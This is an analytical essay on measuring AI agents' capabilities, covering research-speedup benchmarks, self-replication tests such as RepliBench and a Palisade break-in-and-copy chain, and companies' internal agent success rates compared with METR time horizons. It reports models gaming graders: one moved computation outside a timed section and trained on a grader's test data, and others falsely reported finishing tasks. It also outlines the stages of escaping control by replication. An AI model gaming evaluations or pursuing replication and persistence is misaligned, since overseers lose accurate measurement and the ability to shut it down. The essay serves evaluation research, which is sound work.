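Claude Mythos Preview found two tricks that Anthropic had not seen before in its tests. In the training task, it moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the timer measured only the retrieval of a finished result. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded these attempts, and people checked the highest-scoring attempts by hand.

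Some false results may be accidental. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes a kernel that appeared far too fast. It had probably received the block of memory that the reference solution had just used, which still held the right answer. METR also removed 17 other solutions because its timing method could not measure them properly.

Measurement noise can also inflate scores. On one optimisation job inside Anthropic, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished improving the code, most of them repeats of an identical version. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its own notes listed a stable median of about 7.58. Best-of-k scoring has the same weakness whenever measurements vary, because the best result is partly due to luck. Prime Intellect guarded against this by requiring the average of eight training runs from fixed random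 starts to beat the target by a margin. A recipe that was no better than the target would pass about one time in a thousand.

#### Scaffolds

A different scaffold can improve performance as much as a new model. Claude Opus 4.6 made the kernel 190 times faster in the standard scaffold and 427 times faster in an experimental one. Claude Mythos 5, several models later, achieved almost the same speedup, 431 times, in the standard scaffold.

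Some differences between scaffolds are too small to distinguish from noise. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 68.3% of AARRI-Bench's 82 tasks in Mini-SWE-Agent, 64.6% in Hermes Agent and 62.2% in Claude Code. Wang and colleagues conclude that simple scaffolds let strong models do better. But the highest and lowest scores differ by only five tasks (56 against 51), and the standard error of each score is about five percentage points. Kimi K3 scored 52% in Prime Intellect's scaffold and 46% in its maker's own, a similarly small difference for such a noisy test.

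#### Budgets and persistence

Epoch AI points out that many software benchmarks allow an agent $1 to $10 per task, even when a person would need weeks to finish it. An agent that runs out of money scores zero, the same as one that could never have finished. MirrorCode's leaderboard now allows each attempt seven days and 10 billion tokens, the units of text that models read and write.

Agents also differ in how much of their budget they use. Claude Opus 4.8 scored well below Opus 4.7 on the training task because it usually rated its result good enough after one round of further optimisation and stopped. Its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's best. Average scores on such tasks therefore depend on persistence as well as skill, whereas models have far less opportunity to stop too soon on a question-answering test.

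#### Tasks with quick numerical feedback

In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic printed in the September card, METR found the model especially strong on tasks where an agent has a number to improve, such as a speedup, a forecasting error or a count of training steps. The model did much better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 on a low-budget version of the nanoGPT speedrun, though METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had trained its models for similar tasks.

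The same model was below expert level on the two METR tests that need the most judgement. In one, called Sunlight, the agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. The other is a question-answering test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. The weakness therefore appears in both question-answering and autonomous tasks, as the 2024 acceleration did.

METR suspects that much AI research offers sparser and more expensive feedback than these tests do, and that researchers therefore have to predict which experiments are worth running and devise their own ways of checking progress. A newer benchmark, *ARE-bench* (2026), tests agents' research ability in real researchers' sessions and workspaces.

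## Tests of the skills needed for self-replication

An AI system that could earn money, rent computers and run copies of itself on them might keep operating after its developer tried to switch it off. Safety researchers call this autonomous replication. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR, tested GPT-4 for the necessary skills one at a time, and most tests since then have done the same.

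### The 2023 tests

In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built three agents from versions of GPT-4 and one from Claude 1.3, and gave each agent twelve tasks. The easiest were short, such as finding a password in a set of files or listing a news site's most-read articles. Harder ones included installing a small language model on a rented server and writing a new agent. The two hardest were retraining a model to handle longer texts and tricking a volunteer into revealing their university password. All twelve were meant to be easier than real replication, so an agent able to replicate should have passed most or all of them.

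The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and got many steps right, but they could not get past the difficulties in the complex tasks. In the deception task, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions. It researched a different person with the volunteer's name and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong part of a web page. The Claude agent had to make sure its own control software would always restart after a failure. It guessed where the software was without looking, then gave a command that would have shut it down if the software had been running on the same machine.

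GPT-4's strong exam results did not predict its poor performance on these tasks. Further training made a large difference. The released version of GPT-4 completed three more of the twelve tasks than a pre-release version, although OpenAI had trained it to be more helpful and harmless, not to replicate. Kinniment and Sato's team therefore concluded that the agents of 2023 were far from able to replicate, but would not say the same of the next generation.

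### RepliBench

The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, published the much larger *RepliBench* in April 2025. It has 86 tasks (65 according to one passage of the announcement) in 20 families, covering four domains. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and nobody can run a copy without them.

| Domain | What the agent has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
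| Obtaining weights | Get a model's weights out of a controlled environment | Move weights to another server despite security measures |
| Obtaining resources | Get money or computing power | Open an account with a cloud provider |
| Replicating onto compute | Set up working copies on new machines | Make a copy that can itself make copies |
| Persistence | Keep access to those machines and avoid human control | Build a system for controlling a network of machines |

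The institute scores each family by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This measure is generous. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 6.7% of the time has a pass@10 of 50%, and one that succeeds 60% of the time has a pass@10 of over 99.9%. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable when an agent can fail without consequences, as when it fills in a form incorrectly, but less so when the first failure would alert a security team.

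The best of the seven models had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, but in only 9 when the institute used each family's hardest variant. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) identifies this model as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about an hour.

Models did best on tasks with a clearly defined interface, such as a cloud provider's website. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a bank-style identity check, and they struggled to get past realistic protections on model weights or to set up copies that would keep running. The institute expected the identity check to become easier soon, because image generators had improved since the tests.

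These scores could understate the models' abilities, because some failures may not reflect a lack of skill. Models sometimes reported finishing tasks they had not attempted, skipped parts that seemed unethical, or refused to continue after identifying the environment as simulated.

### Scores from 2023 to 2025

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 tracks 11 of the 20 families over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded in more than 60%. These figures are averages over ten attempts, so they are much harder to reach than the same percentages on pass@10. The models were still better at getting money and computing power than at setting up copies and keeping access to them.

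The same report has results for question answering and for ordinary software work. The institute gives its biology scores relative to those of people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who answer 38% of the questions correctly. Converted to percentages, they compare with the agent results as follows:

| Test | Early result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | About 23% (2022) | About 61% |
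| Self-replication tasks, 11 families | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |

Models scored more than half as high as experts on the biology questions in 2022 and overtook them at the start of 2024. On the replication tasks, models scored near zero in 2023 but then gained at least 55 percentage points, compared with about 38 on the biology questions. Both scores were around 60% by 2025, but the two levels can't be compared because the institute gives no human scores for the replication tasks.

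AI companies now have less reason to publish replication scores. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards in its safety policy, then downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI also no longer makes releases depend on it. The main 2026 results come from a different kind of test, in which an agent must carry out several stages in a row.

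### From separate skills to the whole chain

A low RepliBench score is more informative than a high one. The institute chose which skills to test by adapting fault tree analysis, an engineering method that works backwards from a bad outcome to everything needed to produce it. A model that lacks one of these skills probably can't replicate in the way the institute has in mind, though it may be able to do so another way. For example, every model failed the identity check for opening a bank account, but a system that broke into other people's computers might not need an account.

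In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute says that even a perfect score on the component tests would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world. The tests are simplified and often use simulated services, whereas a real system would have to complete the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. For example, an agent that succeeded 60% of the time at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time if it had one try at each, but almost always if it had ten.

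In May 2026 Air and colleagues, who work at Palisade Research, published results for a simple version of the whole chain. An agent had to break into a second machine on a test network, copy a language model to it and get the copy to answer requests. Claude and GPT models can't copy their own weights, which stay on their companies' servers, so they copied an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family. The table gives the share of runs in which each Claude model reached each stage, leaving out runs where it refused:

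| Model | Release | Took control of the machine | Copied the weights | Started the copy | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 94% | 81% |

The three models would have scored about the same on a test of breaking in alone, but their success rates on the whole chain ranged from 6% to 81%. An average over the stages can also mislead. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 100%, 86%, 81% and 23% of the runs that reached each stage. Those rates average 73%, but the model completed the chain in only 16% of runs because it failed so often at the last stage. Opus 4.6 succeeded at that stage 85% of the time, which accounts for most of its improvement over Opus 4.5.

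OpenAI's GPT-5 completed the chain in none of its 47 runs, and GPT-5.1 in none of its 85. GPT-5.4 completed it in 33% of the runs it did not refuse, but it refused more than half the time. Counting refusals as failures lowers its rate to 15%.

#### How realistic the whole-chain tests are

Air and colleagues made the break-in easy. Each target had a single known type of weakness and no defences, and the agent knew which machine to attack. The target also needed a graphics processor large enough to run the copied model, which few machines on the internet have. Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's monitored network would probably attract attention. One considers replication by a model as large as Claude Mythos infeasible for now because of the computing resources it would need.

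Smaller models need fewer resources but are worse at completing the chain. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report Anthropic's experiments from October. A 9-billion-parameter model got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed a simplified chain. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines on a simulated network in four of five trials. According to the Chinese news report *Claude团队又搞事*, from 华尔街见闻, it reached seven in the other trial and was spreading a separate 8-billion-parameter model, not itself.

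Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Nolan quotes Gregory Kurtzer, head of the software company CIQ, as saying that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Kurtzer objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. His objection is a good reason to doubt that small models will soon spread across real devices, but it matters less for comparing models, since a small model that fails even under these conditions is clearly worse at the task than GLM-5.2.

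Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative because the two studies they assessed gave conflicting evidence. Their review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it omits the models that did best on the whole chain. They also note that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions. For example, nobody could safely release a replicating agent on the internet to see how far it got.

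Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of replication. The 2023 team required a system to earn money, obtain computing power, install itself and change strategy when something failed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires only that an agent set up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without supervision. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small model, copied itself in 70% of trials when it already had access to the target. That would count as replication under the 2026 definition but not under the 2023 one.

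### Comparison with question scores

Too few data have been published to calculate a meaningful correlation between replication scores and question-answering scores. The AI Security Institute does not name the models in its charts, so outsiders can't match a model's replication score to its score on a question-answering benchmark. Air and colleagues name theirs, but they tested only three Claude and three GPT models. Each company's later models did at least as well as its earlier ones, so even a high correlation might only reflect release dates. *SOCK* (2025), which introduces another replication benchmark, cites an earlier finding that more capable models get further towards replicating, but that finding does not separate question answering from other abilities.

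In one direct comparison, between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the score on GPQA Diamond rose from 87% to 91%, while success on the whole chain rose from 16% to 81%. The rise in the GPQA Diamond score gave little indication of how much success on the chain had improved. The models' time horizons, about 5 and 12 hours, differed more than their GPQA Diamond scores.

Open-weight models matter especially for replication because anyone can copy their weights. In its trends report, the institute estimated that they were about four months behind the best closed models on an older version of the Artificial Analysis index, which covered mathematics, coding, languages and reasoning, and up to eight months behind on METR's time horizons. The institute suggests that developers of open-weight models may concentrate on well-known benchmarks, or that the models may have more trouble with long tasks. If so,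 the index would understate how far they trail the best closed models as agents.

Air and colleagues' results don't show such a clear disadvantage. Qwen3.6-27B, a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, copied itself in 33% of runs, the same rate at which GPT-5.4 copied a larger Qwen model. These equal rates don't show that the two models are equally capable, because the Qwen agent could hand the copying to a second agent with a fresh context, while GPT-5.4 had to do everything in one session.

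METR also uses more general measures to judge the risk of replication. It concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was unlikely to replicate outside human control, based on the model's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, tasks scored by hand and other benchmarks. The related GPT-5.1 never completed Air and colleagues' chain, which is consistent with that judgement. But Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of about five hours, completed the chain in only 16% of runs, so a few hours' difference in horizon is a poor guide to how often a model will succeed.

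## Hard-to-score tasks and agents at work inside AI companies

The replication tests, METR's time horizons and most research-engineering tests are based on tasks that a program can score. A program can check whether a kernel runs faster, but not whether an experiment was worth running or a report is misleading. To find out whether agents are also catching up on work that a program can't score, evaluators have to rely on people's judgement or on AI companies' records of the jobs their researchers give to agents.

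### Passing the tests and doing the job

In August 2025, METR scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects in two ways. The tasks take an experienced developer a little over an hour on average. METR first ran automatic tests on the model's code. People then read the code and judged whether the project could accept it, a method METR calls holistic scoring.

The agent passed the automatic tests about 38% of the time, close to the rate expected from its 59-minute time horizon. But none of its code was ready to use, as even the solutions that passed had faults such as missing tests, poor documentation or inconsistent formatting. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a passing solution, about a third of the time the whole job would take.

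SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real software projects, has the same weakness. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed its automatic tests, because the code was poor or broke project conventions.

Rejections on this scale would greatly shorten a time horizon. If maintainers turn down half of all passing work regardless of task length, an agent that passes the tests on 80% of tasks produces acceptable work on only 40%. Even an agent that passed every test would reach only 50%, so it could never have an 80% horizon. But counting every rejection as a failure is harsh, since code that needs half an hour of repairs may still save most of an hour. Maintainers also send back plenty of code written by people.

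#### Messier tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues had looked for a similar effect within METR's own tasks, using the 16 features that make work messy, such as limited resources, mistakes that can't be undone, and surroundings that change while the agent is working. They found that agents did worse on messier tasks than their length would predict. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8%.

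Agents performed worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones, but they improved at a similar pace on both.

That finding covers only mildly messy tasks. None had more than 8 of the 16 messiness features, whereas Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper might have between 9 and 15. The trend could therefore be quite different for real research, and METR's original suite had no tasks messy enough to show this.

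### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

TH2, the suite that METR introduced in November 2026, includes tasks that would take a person up to about 200 hours, or five working weeks, compared with 30 hours in the older suite. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9. At that rate, a horizon grows tenfold in a year. It would grow about fiftyfold if the doubling time were 2.1 months and about fivefold if it were 4.9.

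The new estimate of the doubling time is about 110 days. On the older TH1.1 suite, METR had found a doubling time of 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024, and both figures are inside the new interval. Moving to much longer tasks therefore did not reveal a slowdown, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether progress has sped up.

Agents did somewhat worse on tasks that required more resources, possibly because they could try fewer ideas. When optimizing a kernel, an agent can test hundreds of versions and keep the fastest, so it needs less skill at predicting which version will work.

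TH2 may not last long. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was about 17 hours in spring 2026, and it takes only 3.6 doublings to get from there to 200 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the best models would reach the length of the longest tasks about 13 months later, in the middle of 2027. (The two suites may not give the same model the same horizon, so the date is rough.)

#### Tests of judgement

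METR also gave models tasks that only people can grade. In one test, a model designs a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers score the design. In another, the model scores philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models had weaker judgement than experts where feedback is slow or unclear.

The best models have improved at designing evaluations. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". It also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can clear METR's bar without being useful.

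A change in rating can't be converted into a doubling time, because nobody knows whether the step from clearly below to borderline is larger or smaller than the step from borderline to what an expert would produce. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind TH2, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is joining UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

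In the test with philosophical arguments, the model reads a text and scores it, which is closer to question answering than to autonomous work. Models still did worse than people. So their weakness in judgement does not come only from having to act over many steps, and training agents to work for longer would not necessarily fix it.

### What OpenAI and Google have recorded

AI companies can see how agents do on jobs that somebody actually wanted done. OpenAI published two reports about this in the autumn of 2026. The first, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days.

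OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, according to OpenAI figures quoted by Fortune (2026). This ratio measures the amount of work the agents did, not its quality. OpenAI expected the overall pace of research to rise more slowly than its measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

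The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, came out on 18 November and has figures for success. They cover research tasks that agents completed without human intervention, grouped by how long the task would take a person. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
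|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, but they failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks in both groups. An agent with this record can qualify as a research intern only because OpenAI's definition allows human direction.

Researchers can use agents heavily even when the agents have a modest success rate. If a researcher can check in five minutes whether an agent's three-hour job went well, the job is worth trying even if the agent fails more often than not. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

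Success varied widely with the type of work. OpenAI estimated it at 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Ease of checking alone does not explain this gap, because a program can test whether serving code gives correct answers and how fast it runs. Agents have also had more training in software than in any other subject. Code that has to fit into a large company system may fail for the reasons METR's reviewers found in 2025, or the jobs may have been longer.

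#### How success was judged

OpenAI's measurements differ from METR's in almost every respect. METR times people on many of its tasks, whereas OpenAI grouped tasks by estimated human effort. METR's tasks also come with a scoring program, but ordinary research jobs rarely do, so OpenAI had to estimate the success rate too.

The rule against human help also has a different effect in an office. METR writes its tasks so that someone can finish them from the instructions alone, but a researcher who asks a colleague or an agent to find out why a training run became unstable expects to answer a question or two. If the agent asks which of two datasets the researcher meant, it no longer counts as finishing without intervention, even though the question was sensible and took a minute to answer.

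METR's time horizons predict higher success rates than OpenAI recorded. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in June 2026, has a horizon of 11.3 hours. Assuming the average slope of METR's curve, a model with that horizon should complete about 77% of three-hour tasks and 64% of six-hour tasks. OpenAI's figures for October are about 30 percentage points lower in both groups, even though its researchers probably had stronger models by then. OpenAI acknowledged that its models perform worse on tasks assigned by employees than on the easier and more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite.

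Google has published comparable figures in its model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Ratios that the writer Ramez Naam calculated from both companies' data imply that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

### How changing delegation affects the trend

OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and their choices change as the agents improve. A rise from 23% to 46% is therefore not equivalent to an improvement on a fixed test.

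Suppose that all three-hour jobs are either routine or difficult, and that between March and October agents' success rate rises from 40% to 70% on routine jobs and from 10% to 30% on difficult ones. In March, four out of five of the jobs staff give the agents are routine, and the overall success rate is 34%. By October staff trust the agents more, three out of five jobs are difficult, and the overall rate is 46%. With the March mix it would have been 62%, so the recorded rise of 12 percentage points is less than half of the real improvement of 28.

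The bias can also go the other way. If staff start by giving agents mostly difficult jobs and gradually learn which jobs agents do well, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. In this example, if the agents keep their March abilities, increasing the share of routine jobs from two in five to four in five raises the success rate from 22% to 34%.

People are delegating longer tasks. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues studied the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other agent work. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, removes the bias from this shift, but not any bias from a shift towards harder tasks of the same length.

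Users also changed how they worked. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of them ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. Someone watching three agents has less time to step in, which could increase both the number of jobs that finish without help and the number that go wrong unnoticed.

A fixed task with random assignment avoids these problems. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster and randomly assigned each one to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, so nobody could choose an easier task for the stronger model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

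However, the pilot measures people and AI working together, so it can't give a success rate for agents alone. It also measures the speed of a script, a kind of number that agents are already good at improving. Company records cover real work, including work that is hard to score, but unlike the pilot, they don't hold task difficulty constant.

### Naam's comparison with time horizons

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the company records to argue that well-known forecasts greatly overestimate what agents can do. Naam starts from the relationship between the ECI and METR's horizons, which analysts have used to estimate horizons for models METR has not measured. For the models matched to each company's data, this method gives 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

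A second comparison uses the best ECI score available from any company on 1 September 2026. That score gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Naam also compares the two companies' horizons with those in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI systems soon take over AI research. The scenario's horizons are 111 and 114 times as long as the companies' own.

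The internal horizon of about 12 minutes is plausible. Fitting METR's curve to the two success rates that OpenAI published for October gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, and the same calculation for March gives 13 minutes. This rough check treats all the tasks in each group as having the same length, the group's geometric midpoint, which is 2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 hours for the other.

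At 50% success the picture is very different:

| Horizon fitted to OpenAI's two groups | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew only slightly more slowly than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies, at a rate just outside METR's interval. The 80% horizon hardly grew. Naam's other main claim, that the gap widened between June and October, also concerns 80% success. Both 80% figures are less reliable because they depend on extending a curve from tasks that take several hours to tasks that take a quarter of an hour.

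Naam attributes the gap mainly to the messiness of real work, and says that benchmarks tend to use clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to score them. Naam also addresses three objections, about impossible tasks, the choice of index and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead. A fourth possible objection is about how much the person in the comparison already knows.

#### Impossible tasks in the record

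Some of the jobs that researchers give to agents may be impossible. The idea behind an experiment may be wrong, or the agent may lack access to a file it needs, whereas METR's tasks are all meant to be possible. If 20% of the jobs in a company's record are impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80% of them, so its measured 80% horizon would be close to zero.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough test. Suppose that the same share of jobs is impossible in both groups and both months. Dividing the success rates by the share that can be done, and fitting the curve again, gives these 80% horizons:

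| Share of jobs that are impossible | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 78 minutes | 4 months |

The objection explains little of the gap. Even if 30% of the jobs were impossible, the October horizon would be less than five times as long, whereas Naam's ratio is 33. But the objection can explain the slow growth. If 30% of the jobs were impossible, the 80% horizon doubled about every four months, well within the interval that METR found on TH2.

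The true share is unknown and probably varies with the type of work. It can't be large for monitoring training runs, where agents succeeded 79% of the time. The calculation also assumes that every failure is one of two kinds, but agents can do many jobs only with a little help. Still, an 80% horizon from such a record is too unreliable to support the claim that progress inside the companies is slow.

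#### The choice of index

The ECI may also be a poor way to estimate horizons, but an error in the index would have to be very large to produce the whole gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points by the rule of five points per doubling, which is more than the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Earlier forecasts from the ECI and similar indices missed METR's estimates by a factor of about two and a half at most.

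GPT-5.6 Sol has a measured 50% horizon, so the comparison doesn't need the index. That horizon is 11.3 hours, about five times the 2.2 hours fitted to OpenAI's record for October. With the average slope of METR's curve, the model's 80% horizon would be about 2.3 hours, or eight times the 16 minutes in the record. The gap for this model is much smaller than 33-fold but still large. A stronger model would widen it, since both ratios double each time the measured horizon doubles.

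METR's 80% horizons are disputed. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* concluded that they are ten times too long, which would reduce Naam's ratio of 33 to about 3, but most of METR's own alternative curves give longer horizons. Errors in the human completion times matter less, since ErnestScribbler put their likely effect at a factor of 2.3.

Ratios between horizons can also make a gap in ability look larger than it is. Both companies' 80% horizons lie between 2 and 30 minutes, the range in which Fithian found almost no change in difficulty for AI. If company tasks follow the same pattern, an agent with a 12-minute horizon would need to improve only slightly to reach 30 minutes, which would lower Naam's ratio from 33 to 13. A difference of 30 percentage points in success on three-hour tasks probably describes the gap more fairly than a factor of 33.

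#### Differences between companies

Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, in which case those two companies' records would understate what the best agents can do. This could explain much of the difference between Naam's two sets of ratios. The ratio of 133 compares OpenAI's record with the best model from any company, while the ratio of 33 uses a model matched to that record. A better model at another company can't explain the smaller ratio, and OpenAI and Google have similar matched ratios despite having different models and staff.

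Anthropic has not published comparable figures. METR estimates that the pace of progress in Anthropic's models has roughly doubled, but this estimate is for well-specified tasks, so it can't show that the models have become equally good at messy ones. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Naam calls on Anthropic to publish the kind of data that OpenAI has published.

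#### Knowing the project

How long a task takes depends on how much the person doing it already knows. METR's testers are new to the projects they work on. A company will get a much shorter estimate for the same task if it bases the estimate on one of its own researchers, who already knows the code and the recent experiments.

On a few tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff. If OpenAI's estimates assume a person who knows the project fully, a 12-minute task on its scale would take an outsider 1 to 3.6 hours. The ratio of 33 would then fall to between about 2 and 7.

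This could explain more of the gap than any of the other objections, and it could explain all of it if a modest share of the jobs are also impossible. But that depends on whose working time OpenAI meant. If the estimates are for a skilled person who sees only the request, they need no correction. The factor of 5 to 18 also comes from very few tasks, and it may be smaller for jobs such as watching a training run, where there is less to learn first.

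Even a full correction would not make the agents more useful to the company. An agent that starts a job without knowing what the researcher knows has to find out what it needs or do without it, and when it can't, the failure is real. This problem doesn't show up in METR's tasks because the agent and the human tester get the same instructions and are equally unfamiliar with the project. At work, the agent is compared with a person who already knows the project.
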